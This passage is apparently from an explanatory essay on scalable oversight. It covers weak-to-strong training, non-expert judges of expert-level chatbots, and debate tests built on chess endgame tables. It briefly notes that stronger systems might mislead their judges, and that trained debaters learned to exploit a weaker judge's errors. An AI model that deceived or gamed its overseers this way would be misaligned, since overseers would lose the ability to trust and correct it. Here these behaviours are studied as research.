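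In another type of stand-in experiment, a weaker model labels examples and a stronger model learns from them. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the underlying hypothesis that the stronger model will outperform its teacher. If this holds, imperfect human labels might be enough to train a superhuman system. But *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) acknowledges that its weak and strong models differ only in size, whereas future systems may also reason and plan differently from their supervisors.

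### Whether success carries over

The argument for trusting these stand-in experiments is that a non-expert judging an expert-level chatbot is in the same position as an expert judging a superhuman system, since neither can look up the answer. If a method works because checking one step is easier than producing the whole argument, it should work whether the judge is a student or a professor. The experiments can also be repeated with different tasks and wider gaps in ability between judge and system. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues that studies how the chance of successful oversight depends on this gap. A success rate that stayed level as the gap grew would be a much better reason for confidence than one good result.

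However, the non-experts in these studies lacked knowledge or time that other people have. The exam questions in Bowman and colleagues' trial have answers in textbooks, and the chatbot probably learned them from human explanations, which it could repeat in terms a layperson can follow. The readers of the short stories lacked only time. A superhuman system might rely on ideas that no person has explained, and a judge might then be unable to follow even a single step.

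Researchers also use the experts' answers to choose which methods to pursue. Some methods may succeed because their designers adjusted them until they passed, and that feedback won't be available for tasks beyond the experts' ability. A stronger system might also be better at misleading its judges. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training debaters against a weaker judge improved mathematical accuracy but also taught them to exploit the judge's errors.

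*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using these methods in production, so evidence from practice doesn't resolve the question either.

The objections are strong enough that success in a stand-in experiment shouldn't count as proof that a method works beyond human ability. Failure is more informative, because if judges can't pick the right answer on a subject that experts understand, there is little reason to expect them to do better on one that nobody understands.

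Designers could get closer to the real situation by using tasks whose answers computers can determine but experts cannot. Chess endgame tables, for example, include positions in which the win takes more than 500 moves and no grandmaster could find it. Researchers could have two engines generate opposing arguments about whether such a position is a win or a draw, ask people to judge the debate, and check the answer in the table. Every judge, however skilled, would be weaker at chess than the engines. Chess is a narrow subject with exact rules, so success would not show that the method works in physics or medicine, but it would remove the objection that some human expert already knew the answer.
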